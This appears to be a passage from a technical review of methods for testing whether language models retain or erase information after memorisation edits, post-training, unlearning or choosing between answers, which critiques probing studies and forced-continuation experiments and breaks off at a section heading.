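In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used beam search, among other tests, to evaluate edits meant to stop a model from reciting its training text. They collected 634 passages for which OLMo-7B, given the preceding text, reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly or closely. For each passage, they altered a few of the vectors that the model's neurons add to the hidden state, to lower the scores of chosen tokens in the passage, and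 restored the original weights before the next one.

They first generated one text from the edited model by taking the most likely token at every step. They then added 15 random samples and the five texts from a beam search of width five, for a total of 21 outputs per passage. A passage counted as recovered if any output came close to the original. The table compares the new method with REVS, an earlier editing method.

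| Outputs tested | New method, about 5 vector changes | REVS |
|---|---|---|
| Top token at every step | 14.51% recovered | 12.62% recovered |
| All 21 outputs | 24.45% recovered | 32.02% recovered |

REVS looked slightly better than the new method when the model took the top token, but worse when the test included other outputs. When Hakimi and colleagues raised the number of outputs from 21 to 76 on a subset of 100 passages, recovery rose from 25% to 29% for the new method and from 28% to 42% for REVS.

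A recovered passage is fairly good evidence that the edited weights still hold the text, because the passage isn't in the prompt and a model can seldom work out the next 20 tokens of a particular book from the words before them. Some passages will be boilerplate that any competent model could complete. Running the same test on a model that had never seen the passages would show how many.

Allowing up to 20 vector changes per passage cut recovery over the 21 outputs to 2.05%. These larger edits also damaged 53% of the model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts, compared with 19% for the smaller edits. Edits that make certain tokens hard to produce in general would keep a passage from appearing whether or not the model still held it, so the low recovery rate is not enough to show erasure. Hakimi and colleagues rightly claim only that reproduction fell under the conditions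 they tested, not that the information is gone.

### Making the model begin the alternative

An experimenter can write the alternative's first token and let the model continue, rather than wait for the model to produce the alternative on its own. In the running example, the experimenter would write "1 17" and see whether the model adds "13 2".

A correct continuation proves very little here, because the model can produce it without having considered the second path before. Once 17 is in the text, the model only has to look up the edge 17–13 in the prompt and then the edge 13–2. The matched pair doesn't help, because after "1 13" in the other graph the model can look up 17 and then 2 in the same way.

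A harder graph doesn't solve this. If 17 also had an edge to a dead end, the model would have to look ahead to choose 13, but it could do so after reading the forced 17. A forced continuation tests whether the model can still produce the alternative with help, but it can't distinguish a path the model retained from one it has just reconstructed.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose the model continues "1 17" with 8, although no edge joins 17 to 8. It may be unable to follow the edges from 17, or the forced opening may resemble nothing it saw in training. A useful control is to force openings the model would have chosen anyway. If it completes those but fails on the alternatives, a general inability to continue a path is a poor explanation. Erasure also requires that the model had once found the alternative, and this control wouldn't show that.

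Forcing is more informative when the prompt does not contain the missing answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer a set of questions and write out its reasoning. They then replaced each token of the text, one at a time, with other tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 completions from each replacement.

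For one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the completions most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", and the completions abruptly converged on Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that point produced a completely different distribution of answers.

Samples taken after "Mia" have to continue a sentence that already names someone else. If the right answer never appears in them, that doesn't show the model has lost it, and the model's cached states from before the name have not changed. The replacement shows that the weights can still produce the right answer, but it also provides half of the name. Because the question is still in the text, the model can answer it afresh with that strong hint.

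Bigelow and colleagues found abrupt changes of this kind in 63% of the texts for one task and in none for another. They suggest that models may effectively decide on an answer as they write. If so, in some cases there was no earlier decision between answers, and no rejected answer to retain or lose.

Hakimi and colleagues' search for memorised passages indicates how much the supplied tokens can help a model reproduce a passage. They first had OLMo-7B predict each token of a passage while it could see all the true tokens before it, which produced 6,831 candidates. When the model had to write the 20 tokens from only the text before them, 634 candidates matched closely enough to count. The second stage had a stricter threshold, which accounts for part of the drop, but for the median candidate the model's own text matched the original for only two tokens.

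The strength of evidence from a forced continuation therefore depends on how much of the continuation the prompt and forced tokens leave undetermined. If forcing one token makes the model produce the remaining 19 tokens of an obscure passage, the weights almost certainly hold that passage. In the graph, the edge list and the forced token already determine the rest of the continuation.

### Fewer variants after post-training

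Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, tends to make a model's answers more alike. Whole groups of alternatives may have been erased, or the model may only have stopped selecting them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the change through the public checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average.

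One line of models, Think, first learns to imitate worked solutions written by two other models. After this supervised fine-tuning, it kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 38% on average over all tasks. A second line, Instruct, learns from a wider range of sources and kept 62% at the same stage, then lost another 23 points in training on preferences between pairs of answers. Think ended at 38% and Instruct at 34%. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

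Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the final Think model in 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss of variety remained on mathematics tasks, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The narrowing among correct answers is real, but it does not establish erasure, because the sampling settings can hide alternatives to which the model still gives some probability. The study used a temperature of 0.6, which favours the leading tokens by dividing the logits by 0.6 before softmax. It also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95% of the probability.

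If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6 they become about 0.97 and 0.03. If the software applies the temperature before the 95% top-p cutoff, as is usual, the first token reaches the cutoff alone and the second is never sampled. With a logit difference of 0.5, as between 11 and 17 in the running example, the second token would appear in about 30% of samples. Post-training could therefore remove an alternative from every sample just by widening the gap between two logits.

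Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt would restore diversity. The Think models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers prevented this by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but diversity barely changed except for small increases in story writing and instruction following. They conclude that the collapse in diversity is in the weights.

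That conclusion is reasonable if it means that training, and not reasoning aloud, made the answers alike. But it doesn't show whether the weights still hold the missing variants, because the study tried only one change to the prompt and another might recover them. In Aina and Linzen's experiment, adding a single comma raised one reading from a few per cent of the completions to nearly all of them. A researcher who had tried other changes but not the comma might have concluded that the model had lost that reading.

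Measures of variety can't identify what is missing either. The Think line's diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, but Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot determine which perspectives disappeared. They point out that a model could lose a viewpoint and still vary its answers in other ways, or look uniform while keeping the viewpoints that matter most.

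If a prompt brings back a missing perspective, researchers have to check how much of that perspective the prompt supplied. A request for "the other side" supplies little of it, while a request that lists the objections only requires the model to write them up. The second request resembles the forced opening "1 17" because the model can rebuild the rest from what it has just read.

Diversity that returns after further training is similarly ambiguous evidence. The Instruct line starts from the Think model's weights after supervised fine-tuning, and its own fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The old variants may have survived in the weights, but the model may also have learned new ones from the 2.2 million new training examples. Distinguishing these explanations would require training data that does not contain the missing variants.

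## Probing for a path or an answer the model did not choose

A probe reads hidden states from an ordinary run and adds nothing to the model's context, whereas a forced continuation gives the model part of the alternative before testing whether it has the rest. In the running example, an experimenter could save the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes "1 11 8 2", and train a probe to tell whether the unchosen path is "1 17 13 2" or "1 13 17 2".

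A probe can correctly predict the unchosen path even if the model does not represent it. The probe may have memorised its training examples, or the path may be predictable from the model's choice. Most of the effort in a good probing experiment goes into ruling out such explanations.

### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, the experimenter runs the model on many prompts with a known target, saves a hidden state from each run, and adjusts the probe's weights until it predicts the target from the state. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear classifier is enough when the target is one of a few fixed categories. In the graph tasks, node numbers change their role from one graph to the next, so Sion used a probe that scores each candidate node c in the graph at hand:

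s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

Here z is the hidden state and e(c) is a vector representing the candidate's label. The learned matrices U and V project both vectors into a small shared space (8 dimensions in the version Sion selected), and the score is the dot product of the two projections. Softmax over the candidates turns the scores into probabilities. The probe may rely on information from either z or e(c).

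The experimenter then tests the probe on examples outside its training data. Related examples have to stay on the same side of the split. Sion generated 16 variants of each graph and kept each family together, because a probe trained on one variant might score well on another only because the two are similar. Sion fitted 408 probes, covering every combination of 17 layers, two sizes of the shared space, four strengths of regularisation and three random seeds. The best of these will look good partly by luck, so the final score has to come from a third set of examples that played no part in training or selection.

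Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe's training accuracy can be very misleading. They trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's eventual answer from a state before it began to reason. Accuracy on the training examples rose with probe size from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, close to the 0.176 expected from guessing.

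Testing a probe on new examples doesn't reveal memorisation if the same items, such as common words, occur in both the training and test sets. A control task can check for this. The experimenter gives each item a random label, which stays the same in training and testing, and trains the probe to predict those labels. The model is not expected to encode random labels, so the probe's accuracy shows how well it can do by memorising the label for each item. A high score on the real task is weak evidence that the model encodes the property being probed if the probe scores nearly as well on the control task.

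A probe may also succeed because the target is easy to work out from the prompt, the model's choice or the list of candidates. Baselines that use only these clues test for this, and in the graph tasks they are much harder to beat than guessing.

### Two correct paths and a decoy

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided trained probes for their main measurement. They object that a probe's score depends on how predictable the target is, as well as on what the states contain. For example, a probe for a quantity that is always zero makes no errors, even though the states carry no information about it. The objection is fair for raw scores but doesn't apply to usable information, which is zero for a constant.

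Transformers with the architecture of GPT-3 Small were trained to find paths from node 1 to node 2 with either two intermediate nodes (short) or four (long). Every graph had two correct paths, plus decoys of the same length that started at node 1 but never reached node 2. No two of these paths shared an intermediate node.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the hidden states over the prompt from every layer except the last, which on the short task amount to 591,360 numbers on average. They trained one network to compress these states into one of 256 codes, and a second to reconstruct the states from the code as closely as possible. They compressed each short path in a similar way, into one of 512 codes. They then estimated the mutual information between the state codes and the path codes by counting how often each pair occurred together. No part of this procedure is trained to predict the path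 from the states, so no probe can memorise the answer.

For graphs the model solved, they estimated this information for the correct path it did not take and divided it by the information about a decoy. One set of models was trained on the usual next-token task, and the other was also trained to predict the token after next.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long |
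|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

The ratio is above 1 in every case. The decoy is a useful baseline because its edges are also in the prompt, so a model that only copied the edge list into its states would hold equal information about the unused path and the decoy. Knowing the nodes of the chosen path doesn't favour the unused path either, since it rules out the same numbers for both.

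However, the unused path is not only complete but also has a node next to the goal, which a decoy lacks. In the running example, node 13 has an edge to the goal, node 2, and no node on a decoy does. A model that marked the neighbours of node 2 would therefore hold more information about the unused path than about a decoy, even before it joined any edges together. It is plausible that these models do this, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that the states before a short answer carried more information about its second intermediate node than about its first, which they compare to working backwards from the goal. A decoy attached to the goal but not to the start would test this explanation.

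Ustaomeroglu and colleagues take the lower ratios on long paths to mean that information about the unused branch weakens as paths grow. But the short-path and long-path measurements also differ in other ways. For long paths, they estimated the information about each node separately and averaged the results, instead of giving the whole path one code. They also used only every third layer, and the long graphs had one decoy instead of two. Any of these differences could have contributed to the ratio's fall from 7.60 to 1.45.

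A ratio also doesn't show the absolute amount of information. A ratio of 7.60 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.10, or from 0.0076 against 0.001. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against interpreting the absolute values, because these depend on the number of codes. The compression keeps whatever helps most to reconstruct the states, so it could discard information about a path held in components too small to matter for reconstruction. Even a ratio near 1 would therefore not have shown that the information was absent.

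All of these states come from before the answer, so the ratios are evidence only about whether the information was present then. The study did not repeat the measurement at the positions where the model writes "11" and "8", which would be necessary to find out whether something is lost afterwards.

### A probe that did worse than the text

In a November 2026 preprint, Sion used a trained probe to look for the unchosen path in a much larger model. Each prompt describes two branches, A and B, that lead through intermediate nodes to rewards, and asks for the letter of the better branch. A failed probe would mean little if the model were guessing, so Sion first tested four models on graphs with short branches. Three got 55% to 61% right, where guessing gives 50%. Gemma-4-31B got all 40 right, and later got 48 of 60 right on the longer branches used in the main test.

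The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which of six intermediate nodes was the second node on the branch that Gemma did not choose. Sion scored pairs of graphs that had different unchosen branches but the same best answer, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both graphs. Independent guesses would be right about both in 1 of 36 pairs, or about 0.028.

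Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success before looking at the test results. To succeed, the probe had to beat all four baselines on 293 pairs.

| Reader | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.020 |
| Probe on the average of the prompt's token embeddings | 0.000 |
| Probe trained on shuffled targets, best of three | 0.020 |
| Seven text features plus the model's choice | 0.195 |
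| Probes for the other four nodes, then a guess between the two left | about 0.020 |

The reader with text features was right about ten times as often as the probe, even though it had no access to hidden states and did not trace any path across several edges. This also shows that comparing a probe with chance can be misleading, since a probe that scored 0.15 would have been more than five times better than chance but still worse than a reader using a few facts about the text.

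Gemma may still have had information about the unchosen branch. In later checks on the development data, Sion found that the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even the first node of the chosen branch, which the prompt states outright. Yet linear classifiers read Gemma's choice from the hidden states with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, and the gap between the rewards with an accuracy of about 0.93. The states held plenty of information about the task, but the probe could not connect them to node labels. Its vector e(c) was an average of the label's input embeddings, which is the same in every graph and so contains no information about the label's role.

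Sion then replaced e(c) with a hidden state from the point in the prompt where the label appears as the destination of an edge. The new probe identified the first node of the chosen branch about 96% of the time. It identified the unchosen target in up to 82% of single graphs and was right about both graphs in 68.8% of pairs.

The probe's score of 0.688 is not evidence of information specific to the unchosen branch. There were only two nodes at the second step, one on each branch, so the unchosen node can be inferred from the chosen one by elimination. Sion built a control that predicted the chosen node and then took the remaining candidate, and it got 0.818 of pairs right. A larger sample would not have helped, because in this task the chosen node and the candidate list always determine the target. Sion had already prepared a new confirmatory test but cancelled it for this reason.

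### Changing only the unchosen continuation

The next experiment used matched pairs of graphs. Each branch now forked after its first node, with one fork leading to a reward and the other to a dead end of the same length. On the unchosen branch, the fork that led to the reward in one graph led to the dead end in the other. For example, if that branch forked to nodes 5 and 9, 5 led to the reward in one graph and 9 did in the other. Both graphs had the same best answer, the same text for the chosen branch and the same candidates, and each label appeared the same number of times in both.

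Sion also controlled the order of the prompt. In the "late" pairs, both prompts mention the two candidates before the first line that differs. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so the candidates' vectors must be identical in the two prompts. Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit.

Elimination can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 0.5 on a balanced set of pairs. A deterministic reader that receives only the model's choice, the list of candidates and the candidates' vectors gets the same input for both graphs, so it must give the same answer for both. The correct answer is 5 in one graph and 9 in the other, so the reader can be right about at most one of them. Random guessing doesn't raise this limit unless the random draw depends on which graph it is.

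The hidden state before the answer comes after the changed lines, so a probe that uses it can do better than 0.5. That would show that the state changes with the unchosen continuation, but not how the model computed the difference. The bound does not rule out a solver that starts at the reward and works backwards.

Sion at first counted such a pair as correct only if both answers were right, and took 0.25 as the chance level, as for two independent coin tosses. But a probe may tend to give the two graphs opposite answers while assigning them at random. It would then get both right half the time, not a quarter. In simulations of such a probe, the original rule produced a false discovery every time.

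Sion changed the rule before collecting the data. The new rule takes the difference between accuracy on each graph and 0.5, then averages these differences within each family of related graphs. It randomly flips the signs of the family averages many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce an overall average as high as the real one. In simulations without any real signal, the rate of false discoveries fell to about 2.5% or less.

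On the first set of graphs, the probe read the unchosen continuation with an accuracy of 0.479. It also failed its positive control, identifying the first node of the chosen branch from twelve candidates only 39.9% of the time, when Sion had required 80%. The result was therefore inconclusive. Sion added more training graphs and chose a new layer by its performance on the positive control, without looking at the unchosen branch. The table gives the results on graphs outside the training and selection sets.

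| What the probe read | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First node of the chosen branch, out of twelve | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 |
| Chosen continuation, out of two | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 |
| Unchosen continuation, late pairs | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 |
| Unchosen continuation, early pairs | 0.703 | 0.648 to 0.758 |

For the late pairs, 0.521 is not clearly different from 0.5 (p = 0.18). Both positive controls passed, so this is better evidence than the first failure, but it does not show that there is no effect, because the interval includes small effects. If the true advantage were about 0.02, even a new test on 600 families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it. Sion decided not to run a new test, so all the results on matched pairs are exploratory.

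The positive control for the chosen continuation was also easier than the test, because it included graphs in which the candidates' vectors could differ. The 26 families in which the chosen candidates' vectors happened to be identical provide a closer comparison, and there the probe read the chosen continuation with an accuracy of 0.712. Across the 25 families that allowed a direct comparison, it did better on the chosen continuation than on the unchosen one by 0.26, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.40. If this difference held up in a fresh test, it would suggest that Gemma makes the chosen branch more accessible than the rejected one. However, Sion found the difference only after the planned analysis, in a small and selected group of graphs.

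Even a confirmed difference would not establish erasure, because nobody has shown that the state before the answer ever contained the unchosen continuation. The task requires Gemma to compare the rewards that the two branches lead to, and the swap leaves the better branch unchanged. Gemma could therefore choose correctly without recording whether the route to the smaller reward goes through 5 or 9.

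In the "early" pairs, the lines that differ come before the mentions of the candidates, so the candidates' vectors can differ too. Accuracy rose to 0.703. A decoder that used only the candidates' vectors scored 0.445, so those vectors alone don't seem to explain the rise. The best control without the individual graph's pre-answer state reached 0.517. The probe seems to have needed both the pre-answer state and the states at the candidates' positions. Probing only the last position might therefore miss information that a probe of several cached states could find. This comparison was also unplanned, and Sion trained the controls on a mixture of early and late graphs, so the controls may be weaker than they should be.

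From these experiments Sion derives four contrasts, each of which supports a different claim.

| Contrast | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Swaps the unchosen continuation and keeps the choice and other properties as fixed as possible | The signal tracks the alternative |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with readers limited to the prompt, the choice or the candidates, and with controls of similar capacity | The simpler reconstructions in the test do not explain the signal |
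| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task demands and measures how the states change | The states are compatible with a particular way of working out the path |
| Causal intervention | Disturbs the representation of a candidate and measures the effect | The representation contributes to the model's behaviour |

The experiments on Gemma involved only the first two. The ratios of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues come from comparing two paths in the same prompt, without swapping the unused one, so they do not meet the strict form of the first contrast. The framework is a proposal, and Sion does not claim that these results validate it.

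### A word the model is about to write

Gemma had to answer with a single letter, but many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. This adds another way to misread a probe, because the reasoning often names candidates that the model later rejects. Just before the model writes such a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that finds the rejected candidate there may be detecting the next word rather than an alternative answer that the model retains.

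Han and colleagues separated the two signals by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so surface features do not reveal the answer. They used only correct solutions and took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the model had not yet named the right one.

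The two targets need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The candidate about to appear is always a wrong one, so a probe that had only learned to exclude the right answer would already score 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues subtract each baseline and compare what remains:

gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

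Because K varies between puzzles, they average each baseline over the puzzles. The table gives the baselines in brackets.

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

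The probes predicted the next mention very well but the final answer hardly at all. The logical deduction result is somewhat weaker evidence because too few solutions met the original condition, so Han and colleagues had to include positions after the model had named the right answer.

At these positions, a probe can read a rejected candidate with an accuracy of up to 0.966, but the model selects that candidate as the next word of its reasoning. A study that probed only for rejected candidates could easily misreport this as suppression, where the alternative is present in the model but not selected.

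The final answer follows the same pattern. In Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, the probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the mention, it had fallen to 0.389. The effect also appears before the last layer, which is used to predict the next token. At layer 20 of 32, the probe's accuracy was already 0.906 for the next mention and 0.212 for the final answer. At layer 16, the probe could decode neither.

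The low figures for the final answer might mean only that the probe was insensitive. To check this, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states on DecisionDepth and trained the probe again. It scored 0.975 with the vector at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth, 0.249 at a thirtieth, and 0.221 without it. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this form, but the model might encode its answer in another direction, which the check does not cover. On logical deduction, the probe scored 0.177 with the vector at a tenth of full strength, about the same as guessing, so the low figure there is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent from the hidden states.

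Han and colleagues also found an exception to this pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with a probe that could attend to all the earlier states in the reasoning. At layer 22, the probe beat its baseline by 0.628 when predicting the final answer, but by only 0.230 when predicting the option letter that the model would mention next. Even before the model had referred to any option, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.402, so the next word cannot fully explain the probe's success.

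The model answered 102 of these questions wrongly. On those, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The probe had learned to predict what the model would say, so its low score on the correct answer does not show that this answer had disappeared from the states or that another probe could not recover it.

The model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed between DecisionDepth and MMLU. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running both tasks under the same procedure, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. One ended with a higher training loss than it started with. The researchers reported no accuracies for those runs and rightly did not conclude that the information was missing, since simpler probes had read the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966 in Qwen3.5-4B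 on the same kind of puzzle.

### Where earlier tokens become hard to read

None of these experiments measures a loss, because none shows that information about an alternative is present at one point and absent at a later one. An older study, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), does show this for something simpler, the tokens that make up a word. Models often receive words in meaningless pieces. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

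In one study, researchers trained linear probes to read nearby tokens from a single hidden state in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At each layer, separate probes recovered the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the one after it. The researchers trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from a general text collection. They tested them on the names of people, places and works in factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and later on 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

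The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name or word. In "Star Wars", Feucht and colleagues report that the probes can at first recover both "Star" and "Wars" from the state at "Wars", but that both become harder to recover around layer 10. The same probes showed no such fall at other kinds of token, which serves as a positive control that they still worked at those layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces while it forms a representation of the whole name.

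This fits the definition of erasure, but narrowly, because it concerns only what a linear probe can read from the hidden state at one position over a few early layers. A nonlinear probe might still recover the tokens. The effect is also absent at the tokens before the last one in a name, so the state at "Star" still reveals "Star", and later positions can attend to it there. The lost information is part of the input, not an answer that the model considered and rejected.

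The explanation is less secure than the measurement. Feucht and colleagues turned the fall in accuracy into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here the probe reads the state at position t and predicts the token at position t + i. δ(t, i) is the drop in the probability it gives to the correct token from layer 1 to layer 9. The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i = −1 and i = −2. The sign s is +1 if the token at t + i is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. A sequence scores highly if the probability drops for its own tokens but not for the tokens before it.

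If the loss marks the places where a model assembles words, high-scoring sequences should mostly be words and names. In Wikipedia text, multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences the method picked out for Llama-2-7b, but only 5% of those for Llama-3-8b. In both models, the method missed most of the words and names in the text. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, so fewer words need assembling, and that many of its sequences were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". They also acknowledge that there is no authoritative list of the units a model uses, so a high score could reflect an error in the method.

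## Probing after unlearning or an instruction to avoid a subject

Sion could not show that Gemma had lost the unchosen route, because nobody had shown that Gemma ever held it. Unlearning avoids that problem because the alternative is an answer the model used to give, so its earlier outputs show that it held the information. The question is whether the model lost that information during the training that stopped it from giving the answer. A prompt such as "Do not mention white bears" can also stop a model from giving an answer, but without changing its weights.

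In both cases, a probe that finds the answer may have got it from somewhere other than the model's stored knowledge. After unlearning, the answer may come from the probe's own training examples. With an instruction to avoid a subject, it may come from the prompt, which names that subject.

### A new readout for every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues, who proved the theorem about insensitive directions, also probed unlearned models. For each layer, they copied the model's readout and trained the copy to produce the correct answers from that layer's hidden states, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They trained these probes on 80% of the forget set (the material to be forgotten) and tested them on the other 20%. During testing, each probe generates its answer one token at a time. It produces a token from the hidden state at its layer, the frozen model processes the text with that token added,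 and the probe produces the next token from the new state.

The experiments use three benchmarks. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 of the benchmark's invented authors. The MUSE-News forget set has 100 news articles to continue word for word and 100 questions about the news. WMDP-Bio has questions about hazardous biology, which Reisizadeh and colleagues changed from multiple-choice to open-ended. Most of the unlearning methods, such as NPO and SimNPO, train the model to assign low probability to the unwanted answers. RMU instead pushes the hidden states at chosen layers away from their old values.

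One MUSE-News question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed PARS, the method in the last row, to resist probes.

| Unlearning method | Probe at layer 28 | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2005 | 2004 |
| SAM | 2005, then nonsense | 2001 |
| SimNPO | 2005 | 2000 |
| PARS | "2 Silicon Valley techies" | 2012 |

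The same pattern appeared across the benchmarks. On the MUSE-News questions, probes on the last layers did better than the model's output for every unlearning method. On TOFU, nearly all the methods left more of the answers readable in the hidden states than in the output. On WMDP-Bio, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO or GradDiff scored close to zero when a language model graded their answers, but the probes still recovered a good deal.

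Some of these models could still answer many questions about the articles they were meant to forget. NPO lowered the MUSE-News model's score on those questions from 63.7 to 41.3, and its score on questions about the articles to keep from 55.2 to 41.8. A probe that answers questions about the articles to forget may therefore recover only what the model can still output. The word-for-word test shows a clearer change in output, because NPO cut that score from 56.3 to 0.3, and SAM and SURE cut it to zero. The probes still recovered significant parts of the articles from several layers of these models.

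### Why multiple-choice probes missed it

The generative probes recovered more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO, even though RMU had the best score on the ordinary WMDP-Bio test. Its accuracy there was 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, where lower is better. RMU had also done well when its developers tested it with linear probes that answered multiple-choice questions from the hidden states.

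Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a model fails a multiple-choice question as soon as something disturbs the ranking of a few tokens at one position. The content may still be recoverable by a method that generates a full answer. This is plausible, but their probe is also a linear map from a hidden state to logits, so linearity does not account for the difference between the two probes.

The new probe has an output for every token in the vocabulary, so for Llama 2 7B it has more than 100 million weights, fitted to 80 questions. The frozen model also contributes after each token, much as it does in a forced continuation. On WMDP-Bio the grader gives partial credit, so an answer that is roughly on the subject can score where a wrong multiple-choice answer would not. The probe clearly finds something that the older test missed. Reisizadeh and colleagues call it a strictly stronger measure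 of leakage, but that doesn't follow, because the two tests have different targets and scoring.

### The model that never saw the answers

Newspapers covered Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005. Llama 2 may well have learned that date before training on the MUSE-News articles, and a probe could then recover the year of the stag party from the date of the civil partnership. So "2005" at layer 28 need not be a remnant of the article.

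TOFU avoids this problem because its authors are fictional, but it has another one. There are 20 questions about each author, and the paper describes a split by question, not by author. With a random split, the probe would train on about 16 answers about each author and be tested on the other four. It could learn the author's name, country and genre in training and use them on the test answers.

Probing a model that was never trained on the forget set would show how much of a probe's success comes from such sources. For TOFU, the experimenter would fine-tune the same base model only on the authors outside the forget set, train the same probes on the same 80% of the questions, and test them on the same 20%. This model would have no remnant of the forget set for the probes to detect, so only the unlearned model's lead over this score would be evidence that something survived. Reisizadeh and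 colleagues did not include such a model. Their baseline was the original model, which had been trained on both the forget set and the rest of the data.

Experiments on image classifiers show that the missing control could change the conclusion. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget whole classes of images, such as aeroplanes. They froze each network up to its last layer of features, the counterpart of R, and trained a new linear classifier on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. They also trained a network from scratch without the forgotten classes and gave it the same test.

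The table shows the new classifier's percentage accuracy on the forgotten classes. The unlearned and retrained networks' own outputs were right less than 0.4% of the time.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | CIFAR-100, ten classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 75.90 |
| Retrained without the forgotten classes | 77.35 | 60.94 |
| Random-label | 92.49 | 72.08 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 72.66 |
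| SCRUB | 74.79 | 66.92 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 62.32 |

A linear classifier could pick out aeroplanes 77% of the time using features from a network that had never seen one. When the forgotten material was a single CIFAR-100 class, the retrained network scored higher than the original, 85.20 to 75.00. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transferable features. A network that learns to tell ships from birds learns shapes and textures that also separate aeroplanes, and the probe learns from its training labels which of these features indicate aeroplanes.

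Random-label, a method that retrains the network with random labels for the forgotten class, scored 92.49, about 15 points above the retrained network used for comparison. Only those 15 points could be a remnant of what the network had learned about the class, although 92.49 alone would suggest that almost all of it survived. For NegGrad+, the gap was little more than one point on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 it scored below the retrained network.

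Gao and colleagues also produced a case in which suppression is certain. They applied the unlearning methods only to the last linear layer, so the features below it stayed identical to the original network's and lost no information. With Random-label, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93.39%.

They explain how this can happen with an idealised model in which each class's features gather at one point and the readout's row for that class points towards it. If the features stay fixed, training the network to get the forgotten class wrong turns that class's row the opposite way, so the class gets the lowest score for its own images. This proves that the methods can succeed by changing the readout alone, but not that they do so when every layer can change.

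### When a probe score matches retraining

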